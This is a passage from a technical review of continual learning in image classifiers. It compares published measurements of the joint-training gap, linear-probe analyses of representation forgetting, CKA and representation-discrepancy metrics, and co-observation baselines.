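The gaps in brackets are less trustworthy than the decline in accuracy, such as CaSSLe's 31-point loss between five phases and 100, because only the gaps depend on the joint model's accuracy. For CaSSLe with Barlow Twins in five phases, Gomez-Villa and colleagues measured 67.56% and Fini and colleagues measured 68.2%. But Gomez-Villa and colleagues' joint model scored 71.06%, while Fini and colleagues' scored 80.4% with the same loss and architecture. The gap for nearly the same continual learner is therefore 3.5 points in one paper and 12.2 in the other. Gomez-Villa and colleagues trained POCON's separate network for 200 epochs per phase, and if their joint model also had only 200, short training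 may explain part of the difference.

On CIFAR-100 the pattern was similar. With 4, 10, 20, 50 and 100 phases, the gap for naive training was 10.6, 14.5, 20.5, 27.4 and 38.4 points, and for POCON 1.7, 4.9, 8.6, 16.5 and 16.5. CaSSLe's gap went from 5.6 points with four phases to 23.3 with 100. (In their text Gomez-Villa and colleagues put the four-phase figure at 3.3, but the accuracies in their table, 65.4% and 59.8%, give 5.6.)

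On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, adding phases didn't always widen the gap. POCON scored 40.97%, 41.06% and 41.14% with 4, 10 and 20 phases, each about 9 points below joint training (50.18%). Its accuracy then fell to 37.20% with 50 phases and 30.24% with 100. CaSSLe did better than POCON with 4 phases (46.37%) and worse with 20 (38.18%). Naive training fell from 22.34% with 50 phases to 2.80% with 100, a drop so abrupt that training itself probably failed.

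Gomez-Villa and colleagues also held the number of epochs per phase constant, which leaves phase size as the main confound. One of their experiments suggests that phase size matters. On CIFAR-100, they replaced both of POCON's ResNet-18 networks with ResNet-9, which has 6.5 million parameters instead of 11 million. With four phases, accuracy fell by 5.4 points, as expected of a smaller network, but it rose by 4.4 points with 50 phases and by 2.3 with 100. Each phase in the 100-phase split has only 450 training images, and a large network evidently learns poorly from so few. The gap therefore widens with more phases partly because the network is too large for the data in each phase. Experiments that use the same architecture for every phase count do not reveal this effect.

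Current statements about phase count still rest on these older results. In their July 2026 survey, Masip and colleagues conclude that the gap persists and widens, based on four works: the three discussed so far and the paper that introduced PFR. All four appeared between 2021 and 2023, and Masip and colleagues add no measurements of their own. They also warn that differences in how researchers build phases and run probes often make results impossible to compare.

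### The same images in a different order

A newer experiment comes much closer to changing only the order. In *CLIMB*, Lefebvre, Duffner and Lefort (2026) study online learning, in which images arrive in a continuous stream and the network is never told where a phase begins. Each batch combines 10 new images with 128 from a memory that holds at most 2,500. The network trains on each incoming batch three times.

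The experiment ran the stream with 20, 50 and 100 phases. The total number of images that went through backpropagation, the batch composition and the memory limit were the same each time. No schedule restarts at a phase boundary, because the learner receives no information about where the boundaries are. The 100-phase stream therefore differs from the 20-phase stream only in how closely it groups images of the same class.

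The reference is a network trained on data in random order, which scored 53.93% on ImageNet-100. Lefebvre and colleagues tested their own method, CLIMB, against five others, all of them with the SimCLR loss, a ResNet-18 and some form of replay. They averaged over five random seeds:

| | 20 phases | 50 phases | 100 phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIMB | 52.92 (1.0) | 50.34 (3.6) | 50.21 (3.7) |
| CLA-E | 51.03 (2.9) | 46.78 (7.2) | 46.78 (7.2) |
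| CLA-R | 49.89 (4.0) | 46.06 (7.9) | 45.81 (8.1) |
| MinRed | 43.34 (10.6) | 42.70 (11.2) | 41.74 (12.2) |
| Osiris-R | 42.72 (11.2) | 39.02 (14.9) | 39.44 (14.5) |
| SCALE | 33.43 (20.5) | 31.74 (22.2) | 28.08 (25.9) |

The gap still widened for all six methods, but by far less than in the earlier work. Between 20 phases and 100 the methods lost 1.6 to 5.4 points, whereas CaSSLe lost 17.5 over the same range in Gomez-Villa and colleagues' experiment and POCON lost 13.9. For four of the six, most of the loss came between 20 phases and 50. (The two CLA-E entries of 46.78% have the same standard deviation as well, so one of them may be a copying error.)

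On CIFAR-100, the gap hardly widened as the number of phases increased. CLIMB scored 44.1%, 43.2% and 43.4% with 20, 50 and 100 phases, against 50.5% for the reference. Of the other five methods, only Osiris-R's accuracy changed by more than about a point.

Lefebvre and colleagues chose CLIMB's settings with 20 phases and kept them for 50 and 100, so some of its accuracy loss in the longer runs may come from settings that no longer suited the stream. The reference is also weak, at 53.93% against the 77.5% that Fini and colleagues' joint model reached with the same loss function and architecture after 400 epochs. CLIMB's one-point gap at 20 phases is smaller than the variation between seeds, which shows that the order of the images made little difference within a short training budget, but CLIMB might still fall more than a point short of a fully trained joint model.

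The milder decline is also hard to attribute, because all six methods replay stored images and none of those in Gomez-Villa and colleagues' experiment do. Replay may make a network less sensitive to the number of phases, or much of the decline in their experiment may have come from repeatedly training to convergence on very small sets of images. Testing an online learner without replay at all three phase counts would help to decide between these explanations. Lefebvre and colleagues trained plain SimCLR on the stream without replay, but only with 20 phases, where it reached 22.6%.

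CLIMB's accuracy was 52.2% when the number of classes per phase varied at random from 1 to 12 in the 20-phase stream, close to the 52.9% with equal phases. Unequal phases also made little difference with 50 phases. Replacing SimCLR with SimSiam, a loss that doesn't contrast different images, widened CLIMB's gap to 5.4 points with 20 phases and 8.0 with 50.

The forgetting scores did not reflect the widening gap. Lefebvre and colleagues subtract the final accuracy on each phase's classes from the accuracy just after that phase, so the score is negative when accuracy later rises. Fini and colleagues' version cannot be negative. The score was negative for every method at every phase count. CLIMB's score improved from −3.1 with 20 phases to −5.1 with 100, even though its gap to the reference grew.

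### Classifiers trained with labels

For supervised learning, *Class-incremental learning* compares 10 and 20 equal phases on CIFAR-100, with 170 epochs per phase. These results also predate 2025. The main results table doesn't include joint-training accuracy, but it would be the same for both settings, so any drop in accuracy from 10 to 20 phases equals the increase in the gap.

| Method | Final, 10 phases | Final, 20 phases | Change in final accuracy | Change in average over phases |
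|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 9.09 | 4.83 | −4.3 | −8.7 |
| LwF (distillation, no stored images) | 23.25 | 12.60 | −10.7 | −12.6 |
| Replay | 41.01 | 38.69 | −2.3 | −1.1 |
| iCaRL (replay and distillation) | 49.52 | 45.12 | −4.4 | −0.9 |
| DER (a new backbone for each phase) | 58.59 | 53.95 | −4.6 | −1.8 |
| L2P (pre-trained network) | 83.39 | 78.96 | −4.4 | −5.4 |

The gap widened for all six methods, though for iCaRL and DER the average over phases conceals most of it.

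This comparison does not isolate the effect of phase count, because total training and sometimes the network itself change with it. The methods with replay keep 2,000 stored images in all. From the second phase on, the network trains on these together with the new images, which number 5,000 per phase with 10 phases and 2,500 with 20. The 20-phase network therefore processes 29% more images in total, and a larger share of them are old. DER also grows with every phase, reaching 4.6 million parameters after 10 phases and 9.3 million after 20. More training, more replay and a bigger network should all favour the 20-phase runs. Since accuracy fell anyway, the table more likely understates the accuracy lost to extra phases than exaggerates it.

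In the naive row, accuracy fell from 9.09% to 4.83% when the number of phases doubled, because the last phase then had five classes instead of ten. A classifier that assigns every test image to one of the newest classes can score at most 10% when the last phase has ten classes and 5% when it has five, and the naive networks scored close to these limits. Their scores would have been much the same whether or not the features had deteriorated.

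## Separating the classifier's share from the representation's share

Researchers have to measure the features separately from the head before they can attribute a loss of accuracy to either. Several groups have done this since 2022, mostly with linear probes. Their measurements largely agree, but the groups disagree about whether the results mean that representations are forgotten.

### The probe procedure

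The procedure needs a saved copy of the network from the end of each phase, plus the training and test images of the phase in question. To find out what has happened to phase j by the end of phase T:

1. Test the network on phase j's test images right after phase j and again after phase T, using its own head both times. Call the results OUT(j, j) and OUT(T, j).
2. Train a linear probe on each copy's features with all of phase j's training images, and test on the same test images. Call the results LP(j, j) and LP(T, j).
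3. Subtract. The accuracy that a new head recovers, LP(T, j) − OUT(T, j), is the head's share of the loss. The accuracy that even a new head can't recover, LP(j, j) − LP(T, j), is representation forgetting.

The two shares add up to the whole loss if LP(j, j) equals OUT(j, j), that is, if the original head was as accurate as a new probe when phase j ended. This is usually close to true, because the head has just finished training on phase j's images. The original head and the probe must also choose among the same classes. If the head chooses among all 100 classes and the probe only among the 20 from phase j, part of the difference in accuracy comes from the probe having fewer classes to choose from.

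In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in ten phases of ten classes, with a separate head for each phase, and told the network which phase each test image came from. With naive training, accuracy on phase 1 fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, a loss of 61.4 points. A new probe on the final features reached 64.8%. The head therefore accounts for 64.8 − 20.8 = 44.0 points of the loss and the representation for 82.2 − 64.8 = 17.4 points, assuming the probe's accuracy also started at 82.2%.

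The same calculation for three variants gives:

| | After phase 1 | After phase 10, old head | After phase 10, new probe | Head's share | Representation's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, naive | 82.2 | 20.8 | 64.8 | 44.0 | 17.4 |
| ResNet-18 four times as wide, naive | 83.3 | 21.2 | 70.5 | 49.3 | 12.8 |
| ResNet-101, naive | 82.9 | 19.8 | 67.9 | 48.1 | 15.0 |
| ResNet-18, LwF (distillation) | 82.1 | 36.2 | 70.1 | 33.9 | 12.0 |

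The head accounts for 72% to 79% of the loss in every row. Output accuracy also understates the benefit of larger networks. Widening the ResNet-18 raised the old head's final accuracy by only 0.4 points but the probe's by 5.7.

Output accuracy can't stand in for the probe's starting accuracy when the head has had little training. In an online version of the experiment, the naive network's accuracy on phase 1 fell from 18.6% to 12.2%, but a new probe trained at the end reached 39.8%. That is 27.6 points above the network's final accuracy, although the network had lost only 6.4 points. The original head was probably far from the best one for its features, and later phases may also have improved the features. Only a probe trained at the end of phase 1 could separate these two effects.

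### The case that representations forget little

Davari and colleagues concluded that the features of naively trained networks often "undergo minimal forgetting, without losing critical task information". A loss of 17 points is minimal only compared with the 61 points lost at the output, but some of their other experiments showed milder forgetting. When they trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-100, probe accuracy on phase 1 dropped after phase 2 and then stayed nearly flat. With SupCon, a related loss that uses labels to pull images of the same class together, it dropped and then slowly rose. When they split a low-resolution ImageNet into 200 phases of five classes, the naive network's probe accuracy on phase 1 had caught up by the late phases with that of LwF, a method designed to prevent forgetting.

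In *Feature Forgetting in Continual Representation Learning*, Zhang, Dou and Wu (2022) held out some classes. After each training phase, they fine-tuned the whole network on samples of those classes and measured its accuracy on them. On TinyImageNet, CIFAR-100 and a set of video frames, this accuracy kept improving over successive phases, but more slowly than with joint training. The gap grew with the number of phases, fastest over the first ten or so. Replay and a penalty on changing important weights can greatly increase accuracy on old classes, but they had little effect on accuracy on the held-out classes. Zhang and colleagues concluded that representation learning and catastrophic forgetting are "largely separate issues".

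However, their test is lenient on forgetting. Fine-tuning can relearn features the network has lost, and a score on new classes can rise even while the network loses what was specific to each old phase. The test measures how useful the network is as a starting point for more training, which matters to anyone who plans to keep updating it.

Zhang and colleagues did find forgetting when they could observe the features directly. They built a series of artificial regression tasks that alternated between two known sets of features. A small network's weights moved towards one set when the tasks used it and away when they used the other. The weights' similarity to the true features levelled off at around 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

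They then added gates that switch off the units a phase doesn't need, which protects those units from updates. On the artificial tasks, similarity rose close to 1, and after enough phases the network performed about as well as a jointly trained one. On the image datasets, the gates closed most of the gap to joint training over the first few phases, but only a third to a half of it after 10 to 20 phases. The share of the gap that the gates closed is a rough estimate of the share caused by feature forgetting. It could be too low if the gates didn't prevent all forgetting, or too high if they helped in other ways.

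### Relative forgetting

Hess and colleagues, in their 2023 study of feature forgetting, argued that comparing the two losses in points is misleading because output accuracy and probe accuracy start at different levels. Before phase 6, no head has learned phase 6's classes, so output accuracy on them is at chance. A probe already does much better than chance because features from the first five phases are useful for the new classes. Phase 6 can therefore raise probe accuracy much less than output accuracy, which leaves a smaller gain to lose afterwards.

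Their measure divides the loss by the gain. If r(i, j) is the accuracy on phase j after phase i, from either the old head or a probe, then after n further phases

relative forgetting of phase j = (r(j, j) − r(j + n, j)) / (r(j, j) − r(j − 1, j)).

A value of 0 means that the network has kept everything it gained during the phase, and 1 means that accuracy has returned to its level before the phase. These are invented figures for a phase with five classes, where chance is 20%:

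| | Before phase 6 | Right after phase 6 | After phase 19 | Absolute forgetting | Relative forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own head | 20 | 86 | 23 | 63 points | 63/66 = 0.95 |
| New probe | 72 | 86 | 73 | 13 points | 13/14 = 0.93 |

The head lost almost five times as much as the features in absolute terms, but both lost nearly everything they had learned in phase 6.

Hess and colleagues found this pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on MiniImageNet. They divided its 100 classes into 20 groups of five, trained the network on 19 groups in sequence and kept the last for testing. They repeated this with five different groupings of the classes. For classes learned from the second or third phase onwards, relative forgetting was about as high in the features as at the output, and close to 1 in both. For classes learned in the first few phases, especially the first, it kept rising at the output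 but levelled off well below 1 in the features after one or two more phases.

Absolute forgetting should be used to divide up a loss of accuracy, because it is in percentage points, like the joint-training gap, and the head's share and the representation's share add up. Relative forgetting is better for judging whether a method preserves what each phase teaches, but it becomes unreliable when a phase teaches little, since a network that gains one point and later loses two would score 2. When Hess and colleagues trained with Barlow Twins, each phase added little to the probe's accuracy on its own classes, and the relative scores were somewhat unstable. Researchers should therefore report the gain alongside the ratio.

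### The exclusion test

The early phases might be an exception because the network retains what it learned from them, or because the surviving accuracy comes from features it also learns in other phases, such as detectors for edges, fur or wheels. A before-and-after comparison can't distinguish these cases, so Hess and colleagues trained a second network on the same sequence with phase j left out. Any accuracy the second network has on phase j's classes must come from the other phases. The difference in probe accuracy between the two networks is the advantage specific to phase j.

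They ran this test for each of the first nine phases. Right after each phase, the advantage was between 11.9 and 23.4 percentage points. After phase 19, it was between 0.1 and 2.3 points. For phase 1, it fell from 23.4 points to 0.1. None of the remaining differences is more than about twice its standard error, so the test can't show whether any specific memory survives, but at most a little does.

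What the network learned in phase 1 therefore seemed to last only because it learned much of the same information in later phases. Many of the results of Davari and colleagues concern phase 1, so this affects how to read them. A new head recovers 44 of the 61 lost points in their experiment, so the division between head and representation is still valid. But the 64.8% that the probe reached at the end isn't evidence that the network remembered phase 1, because a network that had never seen those images might have scored nearly as well. The same applies to the rising curves for old classes that Ni and colleagues reported in 2021.

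### The cost of forgetting for later learning

The ensemble baseline, which joins the features of the copies saved after every phase, shows how much the lost features would have helped with new classes. Hess and colleagues measured how much probe accuracy on the five held-out classes had risen above that of an untrained network:

| | Gain on held-out classes | Average probe accuracy right after each phase |
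|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.249 | 0.860 |
| Ensemble of saved copies | 0.365 | 0.864 |
| LwF (distillation) | 0.321 | 0.852 |
| MAS (penalty on changing important weights) | 0.259 | 0.792 |
| PackNet (separate weights for each phase) | 0.195 | 0.792 |

The ensemble and the fine-tuned network are identical after phase 1. Counting only what they gained after that, the ensemble improved almost three times as much. Its training was exactly the same, so the difference comes from keeping features that the ordinary network lost. (A jointly trained network would also see classes side by side, so comparing with it would mix two causes.)

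With 19 saved copies, the ensemble gives the probe 19 times as many features as one copy, which alone could make classification easier. Hess and colleagues checked this by compressing the joined features to the size of one copy's with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. The compressed ensemble did slightly worse than the full one but still clearly better than fine-tuning. The ensemble also had a large advantage when they trained with SupCon or Barlow Twins.

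The PackNet row shows that preventing forgetting isn't enough, because PackNet forgets nothing but gained less on the held-out classes than fine-tuning did. Hess and colleagues suggest that because each phase uses its own subset of weights, the features have little in common and don't build on one another. LwF came closest to the ensemble, and the exclusion test showed that it also retained some information specific to phase 6. MAS reduced relative forgetting in the features but hardly improved on fine-tuning here, perhaps because it learned less in each phase.

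### Higher accuracy without better features

The probe procedure also applies to the joint-training gap. Researchers train a probe on the jointly trained network too, then compare the two networks' accuracy, first with their own heads and then with the probes. The gap that remains with the probes comes from the features, and the rest comes from the head.

Cha, Kwak and colleagues (2022), in *Towards More Objective Evaluation of Class Incremental Learning*, provide the necessary figures for six methods. They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100 in ten phases of ten classes and tested it on all 100 classes without revealing the phase. Every method replayed some stored images. BiC adds distillation and corrects the head's bias towards new classes afterwards. SSIL changes the training loss to reduce the same bias. PODNet and AFC restrict changes to the features inside the network and use a special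 classifier. The accuracies are in per cent and the gaps in points:

| Method | Own head | New probe | Gap with own heads | Gap with probes | Head's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 37.2 | 56.1 | 38.4 | 18.2 | 20.2 |
| MAS | 36.5 | 58.9 | 39.1 | 15.3 | 23.7 |
| BiC | 44.6 | 61.6 | 31.0 | 12.7 | 18.3 |
| PODNet | 50.7 | 53.4 | 24.9 | 20.9 | 4.0 |
| SSIL | 53.1 | 55.4 | 22.4 | 18.9 | 3.5 |
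| AFC | 54.9 | 55.7 | 20.7 | 18.6 | 2.1 |
| Joint training | 75.6 | 74.3 | – | – | – |

AFC narrowed the gap by almost 18 points compared with plain replay, and all of the improvement came from the head. Its features were no better, since the gap between probes was 18.6 points for AFC and 18.2 for plain replay. BiC had the best features but was ten points behind AFC in the usual measure of accuracy. It also led when Cha and colleagues trained probes for three other image datasets, where it averaged 52.2% and AFC 46.4%. (The joint network's probe scored 1.3 points below its own head, so differences of about a point in these shares mean little.)

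Cha and colleagues attribute this to the stability of AFC and PODNet, whose features changed so little from phase to phase that the methods hardly benefited from the new classes. Stability is better suited to an experiment in which the first phase has 50 classes and ten more phases have five each. In that setup, AFC and PODNet reached about 68% with a probe, compared with 61% for BiC, because the features from the first 50 classes were already good and worth preserving.

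When the first phase is this large, small differences in how researchers train it can change which method scores higher. PODNet initially beat SSIL by 2.7 points in final accuracy. Cha and colleagues then shortened PODNet's first phase to 60 epochs so that both methods started with features of about the same quality, and PODNet scored 0.8 points lower than SSIL.

Kim and Han (2023), in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, found the same stability on the full ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-18 on 500 classes and then on five groups of 100, storing 20 images per old class. After every phase, they trained a probe on all 1,000 classes, including those the network had not yet seen. Each joint network was trained simultaneously on all the classes introduced up to that point.

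| Method | Probe after the first phase | Probe at the end | Change | Own head at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 60.4 | 52.2 | −8.2 | 31.5 |
| LUCIR | 62.1 | 62.8 | +0.7 | 41.0 |
| AANet | 62.5 | 62.8 | +0.3 | 43.3 |
| PODNet | 62.9 | 62.6 | −0.3 | 58.6 |
| AFC | 62.9 | 62.9 | 0.0 | 59.0 |
| SSIL | 62.5 | 63.5 | +1.0 | 59.8 |
| Backbone frozen after the first phase | 62.9 | 62.9 | 0.0 | 60.5 |
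| DER | 60.0 | 66.9 | +6.9 | 63.8 |
| Joint training | 60.4 | 70.8 | +10.4 | 70.8 |

For five of the methods, 500 additional classes changed the probe's accuracy by a point or less. LUCIR and AFC ended with features of the same quality but differed by 18 points in final accuracy, so nearly all of that difference came from the classifier head.

The frozen backbone was Kim and Han's own demonstration of the problem. They trained only a new set of head weights for each phase, for about ten epochs and without any stored images. It matched or beat every method except DER, which adds a whole new backbone in each phase. (SSIL used a different order of classes, so its figures aren't strictly comparable.)

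The probe on the frozen backbone was 7.9 points less accurate than the probe on the joint network, even though a frozen backbone cannot forget. A gap between probes therefore includes features that the continual learner never acquired as well as any it forgot. Features it never acquired are probably the main cause of AFC's gap, since AFC's probe accuracy didn't change at all. Plain replay did lose features, since its probe accuracy fell by 8.2 points. But it ended 18.6 points below joint training, and the other 10.4 points come from the joint network's improvement after the first phase. Explaining a gap with probes therefore requires probe accuracies from the earlier phases as well as the last one.

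### Measuring drift without labels

A probe depends on a particular set of labels. Other measures compare the old and new features of the same images directly. The most common is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, and Kim and Han describe how to compute it. Researchers pass the same b images through both networks. For each network they make a b-by-b table of the dot products between the images' feature vectors, which records how similar every pair of images is. They centre both tables so that each row and column averages zero. If K and L are the centred tables, then

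CKA = (K · L) / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

where K · L multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. This is the cosine of the angle between the tables. It is 1 when the two networks see the same pattern of similarities among the images and close to 0 when the patterns have nothing in common. Rotating the features, reordering them or rescaling them all by the same factor leaves CKA unchanged. (The version of the formula printed by Davari and colleagues squares both norms in the denominator, which makes the result depend on scale. Anyone implementing CKA should leave them unsquared.)

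Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, proposed a measure called representation discrepancy, which first removes any difference that a linear map could undo. If h_old(x) and h_new(x) are a layer's features for an image x from the old phase, before and after later training, then

D = min over T of max over x of ‖h_old(x) − T h_new(x)‖.

The matrix T is the linear map from new features to old ones that minimizes the largest error, and D is that minimum. If D is zero, T is the matrix in Gu and colleagues' condition for preserving linear separability, so a probe can do as well on the new features as on the old.

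The two cats and two dogs from the start of the report show how the measures differ. The cats' original features were (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and the dogs' were (−1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), so the first number separates the classes.

| Change to the features | Accuracy of a new probe | CKA | Representation discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Second number multiplied by 10 | 100% | 0.28 | 0 |
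| Second number set to zero | 100% | 0.97 | 0.5 |
| First number set to zero | 50% | 0.24 | 1 |

Stretching the second number is harmless, since even the old head still classifies every image correctly, but it lowers CKA almost as much as making the classes inseparable does. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the features vary most, whether or not they matter for classification. Representation discrepancy is correctly unaffected by the stretch, but in the third row it includes a loss of information that isn't needed to tell cats from dogs. Including that loss is useful if the information might matter for a future task, but it is a drawback when trying to explain a fall in accuracy.

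The same problem with CKA occurs in real networks. Davari and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 in two phases and compared their probe results with CKA values that other researchers had measured in the same experiment. In the last block of layers, CKA between the old and new features was only 0.22, but probe accuracy on phase 1 fell by 5.7 points, from 85.8% to 80.1%. One block earlier, CKA was 0.31 and accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. In the last block of a VGG network, CKA was much higher, at 0.66, but accuracy fell by 6.1 points. Low CKA shows that features have changed, but not that they have become less useful. For example, Cha and colleagues found that joint training's features changed more between phases than those of AFC or PODNet, and were also the best.

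CKA is more informative when it stays high, because the features then can't have changed much. Kim and Han found that the early layers of their plain replay network barely changed while the later ones changed a lot. They used this to improve DER by sharing the early layers across phases and adding new layers only at the later stages of the network. The modified version needed about 65% less computation, and its final probe accuracy was 1.5 points higher.

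### The two stages of representation discrepancy

Kim and colleagues also derived an upper limit on D. Let S be the length of the longest old feature vector in a layer. Let ω be the largest distance that any image's features have moved in the layer below, divided by the longest old feature vector there. Then

D ≤ C · S · (ω² + ω) / (ω² + 1),

where C is a constant that depends on the network and the old data. The derivation assumes that a linear map can turn each layer's later weights back into its earlier ones. Kim and colleagues tested this by fitting such maps to three kinds of network, and the error fell close to zero.

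They also assume that ω grows in proportion to the number of later phases. The fraction in the formula then starts at 0, reaches 0.6 at ω = 0.5 and 1 at ω = 1, peaks at about 1.21 at ω = 2.41, and slowly falls back towards 1. (The paper gives the peak as 1.35, but that doesn't follow from the formula.) The limit therefore rises with each new phase during a forgetting stage, then levels off in a saturation stage.

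This is weak evidence that forgetting itself levels off. If T is the zero matrix, the remaining error is the length of the old feature vector, so D can never exceed S in any network. Because the constant C is at least 1, the limit in the saturation stage is no lower than S. Mathematically, D could stop anywhere below S.

Kim and colleagues trained a small nine-block ResNet on CIFAR-100 in 50 phases of two classes each, and on a low-resolution ImageNet in 50 phases of five, then measured how far probe accuracy on phase 1 had fallen. On both datasets, forgetting rose for about ten phases after phase 1 and then stayed within a narrow range. The figure of ten is approximate because it comes from a smooth curve fitted to noisy measurements. D also tracked the loss of probe accuracy fairly well, with a linear fit explaining 88% of the variation on CIFAR-100 and 74% on ImageNet.

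Two further predictions are that a limit on the speed of forgetting rises with depth, because changes in early layers add up in later ones, and falls with width, because each weight matrix changes proportionally less in a wide network. Both trends appeared in the CIFAR-100 experiment. Blocks near the output forgot more and levelled off sooner than blocks near the input, and networks with more channels took longer to level off. Davari and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect of width. Their wider ResNet-18 lost 12.8 points of probe accuracy, compared with 17.4 for the narrower one. The depth trend concerns a block's position within a network, not the total number of layers, and their ResNet-101 also forgot slightly less than the ResNet-18.

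Forgetting leveled off before the network had lost everything. At the end of training, D was still much smaller than it would have been for a network with random weights. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the network retained information about phase 1. But they tested only phase 1, and Hess and colleagues found that the surviving accuracy for that phase came almost entirely from features that other phases also teach. Here too, later phases could have kept restoring the shared features after those specific to phase 1 were gone. Repeating the experiment without training on phase 1 would show how much of the plateau is due to information retained from that phase.

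## What is never learned when data are seen separately

CaSSLe, the distillation method of Fini and colleagues, almost eliminated measured forgetting on CIFAR-100. The forgetting score was 0.4 points or less for all six self-supervised losses, but accuracy was still 7.1 to 14.9 points below joint training. Restoring the classes from the first four of the five phases to their best accuracy would have raised overall accuracy by at most 0.4 × 4/5, or about 0.3 points.

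The forgetting score is also a poor guide to which method is better. When used with SimCLR, EWC, which penalises changes to weights that mattered in earlier phases, had a forgetting score of 0.0 and an accuracy of 53.6%. CaSSLe had a slightly worse forgetting score, 0.2, but reached 58.3% accuracy.

The same puzzle is clearer in the 2021 study by Ni and colleagues. Accuracy rose on every group of old classes, but a gap of about 10 points remained, so a fall in accuracy can't explain the gap.

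Forgetting could still contribute to the gap if gains from later phases hide it. To measure how much of the gap remains without forgetting, researchers need a learner that keeps every feature it has learned.

### Four baselines

The ensemble baseline is such a learner. In their 2026 work on co-observation, Hess and colleagues placed it in a series of four, each of which differs from the one before in a single respect:

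| | Keeps what it learned earlier | Trains on old and new data together | Trains once, from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sequential training | no | no | no |
| Ensemble of saved copies | yes | no | no |
| Incremental joint training | yes | yes | no |
| Joint training from scratch | yes | yes | yes |

The joint-training gap is the sum of three differences in accuracy. The difference between naive training and the ensemble can be read as forgetting, the difference between the ensemble and incremental joint training as the accuracy lost by not seeing the data together, and the difference between incremental joint training and joint training from scratch as lost plasticity. All four accuracies come from linear probes trained on the whole training set.

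Hess and colleagues mostly used data-incremental splits, which are a demanding setting for their hypothesis. If training on the splits separately still does harm, the reason can't be that the network never saw certain classes together.

The first demonstration of the idea used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In phase 1, a small network learned to tell odd digits from even ones on clean images. In phase 2, it learned to tell small digits (0 to 4) from large ones (5 to 9) on images with heavy random noise. The test was to tell odd from even on noisy images, which requires the distinction from phase 1 and the tolerance of noise from phase 2.

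The ensemble did better than naive training but worse than both kinds of joint training. The copy saved after phase 1 has features for odd and even, but noise disrupts them. The copy saved after phase 2 has features that survive noise, but they separate small digits from large ones. A linear probe can only add the two sets of features together, so it can't make the features for odd and even robust to noise. Joint training didn't include noisy digits labelled odd or even either, but the networks learned both tasks at the same time with the same weights, and the tolerance of noise carried over to the odd-even task.

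Hess and colleagues designed this test to require combining the two phases. It shows that the effect is possible but provides little evidence of its size on ordinary data.

### Results on photographs

For that, they split CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 at random into four chunks. The differences between baselines after the fourth chunk, in percentage points, were:

| | Ensemble accuracy (%) | Forgetting | Missing co-observation | Lost plasticity | Whole gap |
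|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, labels | 70.39 | 5.75 | 3.90 | 0.89 | 10.54 |
| ImageNet-100, labels | 80.55 | 2.28 | 2.20 | 0.93 | 5.41 |
| ImageNet-100, Barlow Twins | 71.25 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.92 | 7.17 |
| ImageNet-100, I-JEPA | 59.82 | 5.99 | 2.82 | 6.71 | 15.52 |

Forgetting accounts for between 28% and 55% of the gap. It is the largest part in both experiments with labels, though only narrowly on ImageNet-100. In both self-supervised experiments, Hess and colleagues attribute the largest part to lost plasticity. Missing co-observation accounts for 2.2 to 3.9 points. That is at least about four standard errors in every row, but the standard errors come from only three training runs (six for I-JEPA).

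The co-observation difference also appears from the second chunk onward, as expected. After the first chunk, when all the learners have trained on the same data, the ensemble and incremental joint training are within 0.4 points of each other. After the second chunk, incremental joint training leads by 1.3 to 2.3 points, and after the third by 2.7 to 4.3. The fourth chunk adds almost nothing to the lead with I-JEPA and reduces it slightly in the other three experiments. Hess and colleagues repeated the supervised ImageNet-100 comparison with 8 and 12 chunks, and the ensemble still fell short of incremental joint training.

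Across the four experiments, the ensemble achieved 58% to 77% of the gain that incremental joint training did, so "never learned" would be too strong a description of most of what could be learned from the later chunks. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble gained 9.6 points between the first chunk and the fourth, while incremental joint training gained 13.1.

An ordinary network keeps much less of this. The naive I-JEPA network scored 55.9% after the first chunk and 53.8% after the fourth, so three more chunks left it slightly worse. Fini and colleagues had found something similar with a random five-way split of ImageNet-100. SimCLR reached 67.2% when trained on one fifth of the images for five times as long, 68.9% when trained on all five fifths in turn, and 77.5% with joint training. The result depends on the loss, however, since BYOL gained over seven points from the other four fifths.

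### The argument about shared features

Hess and colleagues attribute the co-observation effect to neural networks' tendency to learn the simplest pattern that fits their training data. Suppose the data come in two portions. Some features would help with both, but each portion also contains its own shortcuts, patterns that work within that portion but not in general. A network trained on one portion and then the other tends to learn each portion's shortcuts, so even if it forgets nothing, it still lacks the shared features. If it trains on both portions together, each shortcut causes errors on the other portion, and reducing those errors favours the shared features.

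The dataset in *Where is the Truth?* (Busch, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) makes it possible to test this. It consists of generated images of four simple objects, and the correct answer is "yes" if an image contains both a sphere and a small cube. Each of the three phases has its own planted shortcut, a kind of object that appears in all of that phase's "yes" images and none of its "no" images. The shortcut is a blue object in phase 1, a metal object in phase 2 and a large object in phase 3.

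In one version of the data, the shortcuts conflict. Blue objects can appear in the "no" images of phases 2 and 3, for example, so "contains something blue" fails there. In the other version they are compatible, because blue objects appear only in phase 1, metal ones only in phase 2 and large ones only in phase 3. Busch and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and tested it on images without any planted shortcut, where guessing scores 50%:

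| | Conflicting shortcuts | Compatible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Naive sequential training | 50.0 | 48.1 |
| Replay with 100 stored images | 51.0 | 50.1 |
| Incremental joint training | 72.6 | 49.9 |
| Joint training from scratch | 95.7 | 50.0 |

The results support the argument well when the shortcuts conflict. Joint training came close to the 97.0% accuracy that the same network reached when trained on images without shortcuts, while naive training did no better than guessing.

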